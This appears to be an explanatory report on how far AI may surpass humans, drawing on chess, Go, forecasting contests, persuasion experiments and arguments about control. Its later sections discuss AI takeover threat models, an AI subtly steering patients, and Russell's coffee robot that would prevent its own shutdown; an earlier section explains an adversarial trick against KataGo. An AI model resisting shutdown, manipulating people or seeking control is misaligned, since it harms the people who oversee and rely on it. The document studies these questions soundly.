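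These cases count against the idea that machines always pass quickly through the range of human ability. But they end in 2020 and mostly concern programs built for a single task. Language models may be different. Wang noted that in December 2024 models began to solve the hardest problems in an American school mathematics competition. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, AI helped solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics less than two years later.

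The chess data are also evidence that human level is not a natural stopping point. Machines gained about 43 rating points a year while catching up with the best humans. Over the next 14 years they gained about 47 a year, so progress did not slow once they were ahead.

### Reasons to expect a small gap

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand any explanation. His argument relies on a result from computer science that any general-purpose computer can do whatever any other can, given enough time and memory. A person can follow any procedure step by step and write down what they can't remember. On this view, an AI might think faster and remember more, but people could understand whatever it understood, and they could use computers to make up the difference.

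If Deutsch is right, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is a poor guide to the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Chimpanzees are not universal explainers, so they differ from us in kind. A superintelligence would be a universal explainer like us, with better hardware.

But universality allows for a huge gap in practice. A person could do all of a language model's calculations by hand, but with the 200-billion-number model described earlier, a single token would take nearly 13,000 years at one operation a second, without sleep. Even then, the person might not understand the answer. Deutsch's point about computers doesn't remove this gap, because the person might have to use the AI whose thinking they were trying to match.

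Another view is that AI will be better equipped than people without being more intelligent. An AI with more memory and faster processing might do the same kinds of thinking as people on a larger scale, just as a crane lifts things as people do but can lift much more. Supporters of this view also argue that an expert can explain almost anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so it is hard to see what a fundamentally incomprehensible insight would be.

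This disagreement is partly about words, since Bostrom would count a mind that was only faster than a human one as a speed superintelligence. An insight that takes 200 years to explain is of little use to a minister who has to decide within days. Being much better equipped than humans may be enough for an AI to outthink a government.

Extra computing power could also bring diminishing returns. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their computing power doubles. A thousand times the computing power is about ten doublings, which would add 300 to 600 points. The program would then have an expected score of 85–97% against its original version, which is a large improvement, though it would be odd to call it playing 1,000 times better.

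Extra size may help brains more than extra computing power helps chess programs. People's brain size has a correlation of about one third with their intelligence, and doubling it would be an increase of about seven standard deviations. From this, Grace estimated that doubling the size of a brain might add about 300 Elo points, five to ten times as much as doubling a chess program's computing power. She warned that each step of the calculation was doubtful. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns too, partly because the cells use most of their energy to communicate.

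Genewein and colleagues discuss another reason an individual AI might remain near human level, which they call the "abstraction barrier". Current models learn mostly from concepts that people have already worked out, such as force or cause. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but only on science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Such a model might combine human ideas faster than any person could without coming up with fundamentally new ones. To come up with new ones, it might have to learn from raw observations and test its ideas by experiment, which would limit its progress to the pace of physical processes.

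No one has trained such a model on that scale, so this is a prediction. Few people would have arrived at general relativity from the science of 1650 either, because the theory took another two and a half centuries of mathematics and experiments. A fairer test would compare the model with a whole scientific community that could make its own observations.

### Limits on any intelligence

Some limits apply however intelligent a machine is. Genewein and colleagues group them into six kinds.

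| Limit | What it means |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information. |
| Real time | Experiments take time, unless a computer can simulate them accurately enough. |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and building the others takes time, energy and materials. |
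| Ignorance | Measurements are incomplete and imprecise, which limits both prediction and control. |
| Complexity | Solving some problems exactly would take far more computation than any computer could do. |
| Logic | Some questions have no general method of solution, such as whether a given program will ever stop. |

Weather forecasting illustrates the limit on prediction. Suppose errors in a forecast double every two days. After 20 days, an error has doubled ten times and is about 1,000 times its original size. Measurements 1,000 times more precise would therefore extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise would extend it by about 40.

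Real weather is probably even less predictable. Errors in small features, such as individual thunderclouds, can double within hours, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Many meteorologists think detailed forecasts are limited to about two weeks. A superintelligence would do no better than this unless it could control the weather.

Chess shows how complexity can limit the benefit of more computing power. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examines every possibility must consider 35 positions to look one move ahead, 1,225 to look two moves ahead (one by each side), and about 43,000 to look three ahead. Because each extra move multiplies the work by 35, and 35 × 35 is a little over 1,000, a computer 1,000 times as powerful can look only about two moves further ahead.

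Good chess programs search more selectively than this. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips moves once the program has found a reply that rules them out. If the program examines the best moves first, it needs to consider only about the square root of the number of positions, so the same computer can look about twice as far ahead. Modern programs also learn to judge which positions are promising, much as strong players do. Genewein and colleagues say that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because the full search would be far too large. But beating every human takes much less computation, and programs already do it.

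Many other complexity limits are similar. They describe how much computation it takes to solve the hardest version of a problem exactly, but a delivery company only needs routes that are better than its competitor's. Genewein and colleagues conclude that we can rarely use the known limits to determine whether a superintelligence could do something specific, such as cure ageing. Often the only way to find out how good an approximate solution can be is to find one and try it.

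Chips are also far from the physical limits on energy efficiency. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The chips in the earlier estimate of AI's electricity use need about 3.5 × 10⁻¹² joules for each operation, more than a billion times as much. Even if each operation has to erase 1,000 bits, chips could in principle be about a million times more efficient.

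Even if a machine could do only slightly better than people, its lead could still be decisive. If uncertainty about a battle doubled every day, 1,000 times better information would let a general predict only about ten days further ahead. Against an enemy who could predict two days ahead, that might be enough to win the war. But in a long-term forecast of the economy, both sides might be guessing.

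### Self-improvement as a route to a larger gap

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and he called this an "intelligence explosion". If he was right, people would only have to build the first machine slightly above human level, and the machines could widen the gap themselves.

His argument also requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. If each generation of AI researchers does 10% more research a year than the last, then after 50 generations they do about 117 times as much as the first. But if the first improvement is 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

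The philosopher David Thorstad gave five reasons for doubt in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024):

- Sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence would be extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures.
- A single bottleneck, such as a slow experiment, can hold up progress even when everything else improves.
- Hardware cannot keep improving forever, because of physical limits.
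- Intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power and software behind it.

Thorstad argued that supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis had not provided strong enough evidence to overcome these objections, but he did not show that such an explosion was impossible.

There is good evidence that ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers would be much easier to add than human ones. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many copies of its artificial researchers after about 15 months. They therefore suspect that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may be only a minor obstacle. But their reply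 covers only the thinking involved in research, and the additional researchers could still have to wait for the results of experiments.

Whether progress speeds up depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the amount of research each improvement requires. Suppose AI does all the research on its own software, and each doubling of efficiency lets twice as many copies work on the next one. If each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the last, it takes 70% as long. If it takes four times as much, it takes twice as long, and progress slows down. In the first case, these assumptions imply infinitely many doublings in a little over three times as long as the first one took. That is impossible, so at some point the research must start getting harder faster or the software must reach a limit.

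In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill considered AI that improved its software, designed better chips and produced more of them. They thought effective computing power might increase by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude, or at least 10²⁰ times, before it reached physical limits. If the estimate is even roughly right, it is a good answer to Thorstad's objection about hardware, because the physical limits would be too distant to stop an intelligence explosion early on.

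It doesn't answer his objection that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. With 10²⁰ times the computing power, a chess program that examined every possibility could look only about 13 moves further ahead, counting both sides' moves. A better program would gain 2,000 to 4,000 Elo points, at 30 to 60 points per doubling of computing power, if that trend could continue so far. Nobody knows whether ability in scientific research or military strategy would grow more like the first program's or the second's.

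Thorstad's objections are weaker against an advantage that comes from running many copies of an AI. More chips and more efficient software could keep increasing the number of copies even if self-improvement stalled and no copy ever became much cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective computing power grew tenfold a year for a decade, a developer could run ten billion copies for every one it can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. They stress that the trend might end much sooner.

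## What fields where machines compete with people show

The physical limits leave room for an enormous gap between machines and people. The size of the gap at a particular task is easier to judge where the two compete directly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor made one of the most testable claims that the gap will stay small. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

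Narayanan and Kapoor make the comparison demanding by including teams as well as individuals and by allowing people to use simple automated tools. They regard tool use as part of human intelligence, so they see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who have its help.

They accept that machines can go far beyond the best human at chess, where human limitations matter a great deal, but they think few real-world tasks are like that. They believe much of the error in forecasting and persuasion is "irreducible" because it comes from chance rather than poor thinking, and that trained people are already close to the limit. They do acknowledge that slowness is a serious human weakness.

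A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says both predictions are false or soon will be. The evidence from 2026 is stronger against the prediction about persuasion than against the one about forecasting, though neither has had a decisive test.

### Forecasting

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

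The score also shows what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by irreducible error. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything anyone could know. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and could expect a score of 0.21, while a good one who said 60% could expect 0.22. It would take about 340 independent questions like this for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Even a perfect machine would therefore look only slightly better than a good forecaster, and a short contest might not reveal the difference.

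As recently as 2025, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of the best models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the site's human crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model that year scored 0.101 on the institute's own test, ForecastBench, while superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better).

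ForecastBench only asks about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have read the answers during training. In tests on past events, the answers can leak. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 on questions that had already resolved, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. The system's developers found that leaks affected 1.65% of its search results. They also tried it on 64 live prediction markets, too few to distinguish its accuracy from the markets'.

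In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

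The benchmark has two kinds of question. Programs generate some from data such as share prices and economic statistics. AI has an advantage on these because it can look up a lot of data quickly. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster on this second kind too, the first time an AI had done so under its developer's name.

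There are two serious objections to this comparison. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a "frozen baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their reputation, but the institute concedes the point and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

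The other objection is that forecasters see the current market price when they answer the market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the scores of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. None clearly beat the price after a correction for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Copying the price would have given 442 of the forecasters a better score. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore show mainly that an AI has learned when not to change a good estimate.

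Metaculus ran a cleaner contest between January and April 2026, with people and machines answering the same questions at the same time. A team of ten professional forecasters faced a team of the best bots on 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. According to Metaculus, the bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous such contest, in the second quarter of 2025, it was −20.03. These scores mean that the bots gave the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did in 2025, and roughly 1% less in 2026.

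The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a wider margin. Nine of the ten professionals also outscored every individual bot. Combining all 173 bots in the tournament gave worse forecasts than combining the best few.

On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing power and data, and reckons it took him less than 150 hours. His system beat those of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

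The cup is weaker evidence about the best human forecasters than the professionals' contest is. Entrants compete individually, and the world's best forecasters don't necessarily enter. In a large field of roughly equal competitors, the winner also needs some luck. Good Judgment adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that superforecasting is a team process that combines the views of a diverse group.

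None of these contests shows AI meaningfully outperforming a trained human team, so Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far. But their prediction was about geopolitics, whereas the Metaculus questions ranged from Tesla's deliveries to sport. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, may offer a closer test. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares the forecasts of three AI companies with those of experts and the Metaculus community.

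But the prediction looks much less safe than it did in 2025. In February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Five months later, the institute reported that AI had probably reached parity.

Even when AI and human forecasters are equally accurate, they can also differ greatly in speed and price. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with another start-up, Preseen, describes an AI reading election results in Amharic for one question and monitoring Vatican newsletters for another. A foreign ministry that could afford superforecasters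 only for its ten most important questions could put ten thousand questions to an AI.

The start-ups' stories about making money deserve more caution. The Straits Times article *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Kalshi has many traders, and newspapers rarely write about those who used AI and lost money.

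### Persuasion

The largest test of AI persuasion against skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran the study, rather than any of the companies that developed the models.

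In the first experiment, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. The human partners were members of the public, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Both the debaters and the tournament winners competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

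| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage held on all ten topics. Forty-three of the debaters then spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their own earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

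Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did close the gap. It normally wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Both people and AI were more persuasive when they made more claims, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with how strongly they felt their partner had made things up.

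The last two experiments used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI changed opinions by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In the final experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for during the previous seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised average donations by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

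When the researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

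Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey, and they often give to charity willingly. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier study, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether an AI could talk an official into leaking a password or a voter into supporting a candidate who would make that voter poorer.

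But the results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained people were already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, an AI could not have raised three times as much as professional fundraisers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people with AI assistance might have matched the AI, and that its advantage came from speed, which they had made an exception for. Participants couldn't paste in text, so the human persuaders had to type everything during the conversation.

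The experiments also leave out much of what happens in politics. Each participant heard from only one persuader, whereas voters hear from both sides. The human persuaders were strangers communicating by text, and a trusted colleague speaking in person might do better. To influence a minister, an AI would also have to get the minister to talk to it for 14 minutes.

### Chess with a handicap

In chess, we can test how large a disadvantage better play can overcome if the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. Players traditionally value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, so each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. Starting without a knight means giving up about 8% of that total, and starting without a queen about 23%.

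In 2008, the grandmaster Vadim Milov narrowly beat Rybka, one of the best programs of the time, in a match where Rybka started most of the games with a small material handicap. In 2016, the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's leading players, 2½ to 1½. Komodo gave him a different small advantage in each of the four games, such as an extra pawn or several free moves at the start. More recently, versions of the program Leela trained for handicap chess have beaten grandmasters, mostly in fast games, after starting without a knight.

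The special training matters because an ordinary chess program is built to assume that its opponent will always find the best reply. When it starts a knight down, it evaluates every line of play as losing and has little basis for choosing one that a person would find difficult. The handicap versions are better at keeping the position complicated until the opponent makes mistakes. People make fewer mistakes when they have more time, so the same handicap is harder to overcome in a slow game. A grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time should still win.

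Superior play in chess can therefore make up for a substantial disadvantage in material, but only up to a point. The result doesn't carry over directly to politics, where there is no agreed way to score the value of an army or a central bank. A government would have an advantage much larger than an extra knight over an AI that started without money, soldiers or legal authority. However, it could lose some of that advantage without noticing, for instance if someone broke into its computers.

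### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go shows that a machine far above human level can still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it at ordinary Go.

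The trick is simple enough for a person to learn. The attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used the method in 2023 to win 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

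A later paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested three defences: training programs on examples of the trick, training them repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically to defeat it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same trick.

The weakness shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still be unreliable against an opponent who looks for its mistakes. But a computer had to play a very large number of practice games against KataGo to find the trick. A government might be able to find and use a similar weakness in a hostile AI if it had its own copy to test and the AI didn't correct the weakness first, but without a copy it might have only one chance.

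### Mathematics and research

Progress has been especially fast in mathematics. In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level problems with definite answers. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In June 2026, Epoch published an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection and left Tier 4 with 43 problems. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its problems could no longer distinguish between the best models.

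These problems test whether a model can find an answer that a mathematician already knows. A proof of something new is harder to grade. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 include claims about famous open questions. The computer-checkable proofs among them are in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program can check every logical step. A reader doesn't have to trust OpenAI about those steps, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in ordinary mathematical language. OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

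Official recognition of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis claimed at Anthropic will take time. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, and the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny before it awards one.

The evidence is much less favourable to AI in open-ended research, where nobody has specified what a correct answer would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected the results in both cases studied. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with an OpenAI model and got a similar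 outcome.

Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may be especially hard on a rival answer to their own question. The study still distinguishes the engineering, which the agents could do, from producing a result that experts would accept. Narayanan and Kapoor's August article on the case studies is titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research" in *At a glance*, a list of their most important essays.

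Their broader argument doesn't depend on their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said AI might transform work as much as electricity did, but over decades, because so many bottlenecks lie between a more capable model and its effects on the economy. He could be right about this even if an AI became far better at persuasion than any person.

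### From contests to statecraft

The fields differ in how easily someone can check an answer, how soon feedback arrives and how much depends on chance.

| Field | Can someone check the answer? | How soon? | Role of chance | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Minutes or hours | None in the rules | Machines far ahead, with some exploitable weaknesses in Go |
| Mathematics | Yes, if there is a known answer or a formal proof | Seconds to months | None in the answer | AI has exhausted a research-level test, while some claimed proofs await checking |
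| Persuasion | Yes, by survey or donation | Minutes, but lasting effects take months | Moderate | AI ahead in text conversations |
| Forecasting | Yes, once the event happens | Days to decades | Large | About level with the best people over months, but much faster |
| Open-ended research | Only by expert judgement | Months or years | Moderate | AI behind in both case studies |
| Statecraft | Often disputed even afterwards | Years or decades | Large | No direct test |

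Machines have their clearest lead over people where answers are quick to check, which also makes training easier. Forecasts usually take longer to check because the outcome isn't known yet. Developers can partly get around this by giving an AI only the information available before some past event and comparing its forecast with what happened, as often as they like. They can't do this with a policy that no government tried, because there is no outcome to compare with the forecast.

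Ministers need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if they made a particular decision. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A year later, experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters, and they were working on a better test.

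The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on many times from the same point to see how much difference the decision made. If AI can predict those differences, that will be some evidence that it understands cause and effect in a complicated contest. Freeciv is far simpler than a real country, and all its rules are in the program.

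There is also little evidence on how well AI forecasts over long periods. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months, while it takes decades to judge whether a pension reform or a new submarine has worked. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thought human judgement was still better for forecasting years ahead, though competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. Both people and AI can also fail when events don't follow past patterns. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures to foresee the speed of AI progress. Governments most need good forecasts in wars and other crises, when past patterns may be a poor guide.

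Even a small advantage in judgement could matter if an AI used it often enough. Suppose a minister makes the right choice 50% of the time and an AI 52% of the time. On a single decision, such as whether to go to war, the AI would be right and the minister wrong 26% of the time, and the reverse would happen 24% of the time. Over 10,000 independent decisions, such as which tax returns to audit, the AI would have about a 99.8% chance of making more correct choices than the minister.

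## What it would mean for humans to be the second most intelligent

An AI could make better choices than a minister while the minister still had the power to decide. People who say humans will come "second" often do not separate ability from control in this way. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) made a claim about ability, that people soon will not be, and arguably already are not, the most intelligent beings on the planet. His subtitle added a claim about control, that humanity's destiny is now mostly out of our hands. Other writers use the same phrase to mean that people will have no useful work, or that their lives will get worse.

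| Sense of "second" | What it means | What it requires besides lower rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rank in ability | AI outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks | Nothing |
| Loss of control | People no longer decide the matters that affect them most | AI pursues aims of its own and can impose them, or people hand over the decisions |
| Loss of economic value | Nobody will pay a living wage for human work | AI does the work for less than it costs to support a person, and customers don't mind |
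| Loss of welfare | People live worse lives, or die | Whoever controls the resources spends too little of them on people |

The best human chess players have ranked below machines for about 20 years. They still earn prize money because audiences want to watch people play, and human federations still write the rules. A pensioner with a vote and a comfortable income, by contrast, has lost most of her economic value but keeps control of her life and lives well.

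AI's abilities are uneven, so people could be second at some tasks and first at others. Calling them second also doesn't specify how far behind they are. Weyl, who regards whole societies as superintelligences, would question ranking people against AI at all. Harvard Gazette reports his view that separating AI from people makes AI systems dangerous and unproductive. If people and AI work as one collective, it makes less sense to ask which is more intelligent.

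### From lower rank to loss of control

In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities. The machines would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC talk the same year, he allowed that people might keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought we would still feel humbled as a species.

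The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the worry its best-known form, the "gorilla problem", in *Human Compatible* (2019). Humans and gorillas share ancestors that lived some ten million years ago. Gorillas are stronger than we are, yet their survival now depends on what we do. Russell asked whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Most of the damage to gorillas came from people who wanted land, timber or meat and had nothing against gorillas. Mountain gorillas have since recovered to just over 1,000 because governments and charities protect them, but they have no more control over their future than before.

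The comparison with gorillas skips several steps, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to fill in. His *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) calls the result the "second species argument":

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

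Only the first premise is about how humans rank in intelligence. Someone could accept it and still expect AIs to have no large goals of their own, to share our goals, or to lack the means to take over. The fourth premise doesn't follow from the other three, since even a hostile AI would need something like a decisive strategic advantage to take over.

Hinton said in 2025 that anyone who wants to know what life is like below the top intelligence should ask a chicken. Chickens' welfare depends on what people want from them, and most don't have good lives despite their great economic value. Smith's pet rabbit depends on people in the same way, but it lives comfortably even though it brings in no money.

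Smith's own comparison starts with that rabbit, which bit his finger by accident. A tiger's bite could have killed him, so people sensibly keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are, and Smith says we will spend the rest of our lives "sleeping next to a tiger". This is a fair warning about danger, but it is odd as evidence about intelligence. Tigers are stronger than people but less intelligent, and people keep thousands of them in cages. If the example is a guide, we should expect a more intelligent AI to confine humans.

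All these comparisons leave out the fact that people train AI, can test it before release and can pass laws about what it may do. Gorillas had no such influence over the first humans. Hinton has said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, although less able adults often control more able ones. He proposed that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct. But a baby gets care without choosing how its mother spends the family's money, so it is a better example of welfare than of control.

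### Ministers, patients, owners and children

A finance minister usually knows less economics than the officials who brief them, but the law gives the final decision to the minister, who can often replace an adviser. Rivalry among experts also protects the minister, because an official who hides the cost of a policy risks being exposed by another department, the opposition's economists or a journalist. Governments could keep some of this protection by taking advice from several companies' AI systems, rather than from copies of one model, which would share the same blind spots.

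OpenAI describes its relationship with its AI in similar terms. Fortune (2026) quotes its statement that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, so for now people do more than approve the results. However, several teams have stopped holding sessions to help researchers with problems, because agents now handle much of that work.

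A patient can keep control with very little expertise. In English law, an adult with the mental capacity to decide can refuse treatment even if the refusal will be fatal, and a surgeon who operates anyway may face prosecution. Patients can also see some results for themselves, such as whether they can walk again. The right to refuse would easily extend to treatment by AI, but a patient's choice depends on how the options are described. An AI might steer the patient toward a particular choice without breaking the rule on consent, especially since people in the persuasion experiments were poor at noticing falsehoods. The threat of prison that deters a surgeon would have to apply to the AI's owner or developer instead.

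Owners rely heavily on their power to dismiss managers, but that power can fail. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main funder, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, as James O'Sullivan recounts in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025). Altman returned within days and most of the board left. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but the company depended too much on him and his supporters for his dismissal to last.

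A government that depended on its AI could have the same problem, even if the AI did nothing to resist being switched off. The power to switch off its AI would be much more useful to a hospital that regularly practised working without it, or that could change suppliers within a day.

People might hope that a superintelligence would serve them well even if they didn't control it, as trustees do for a child. A ten-year-old who inherits £2 million controls none of it, but the law requires the trustees to use the money for the child's benefit. A court can replace them if they don't, and the child can sue them after growing up. This arrangement would be hard to copy with a superintelligence, because people would not catch up with it the way a child catches up with the trustees. A judge can also understand a dishonest trustee's accounts about as well as the trustee can, but would probably need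 other AIs to explain what a superintelligence had done.

Ministers, patients, owners and children all benefit from the police, judges and rival experts being human too. Experts also need other people for a salary, a reputation and somewhere safe to live, so they share many of those people's interests. These cases are good evidence that lower ability does not by itself bring loss of control, but they don't help much in predicting the effects of a very large gap, because the minister and the official can usually follow each other's reasoning.

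### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the idea that greater intelligence leads to control. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals that competed for status, that intelligence doesn't produce it, and that people can design AI without it. LeCun also often points out that the cleverest people are rarely those who most want power, which fits the Swedish figures on executives and members of parliament.

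This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a clever machine must be ambitious the way some people are, but control is useful for many purposes besides status. Russell's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. When Russell made this point in a public debate in 2019, LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would build such a machine without safeguards in its objectives.

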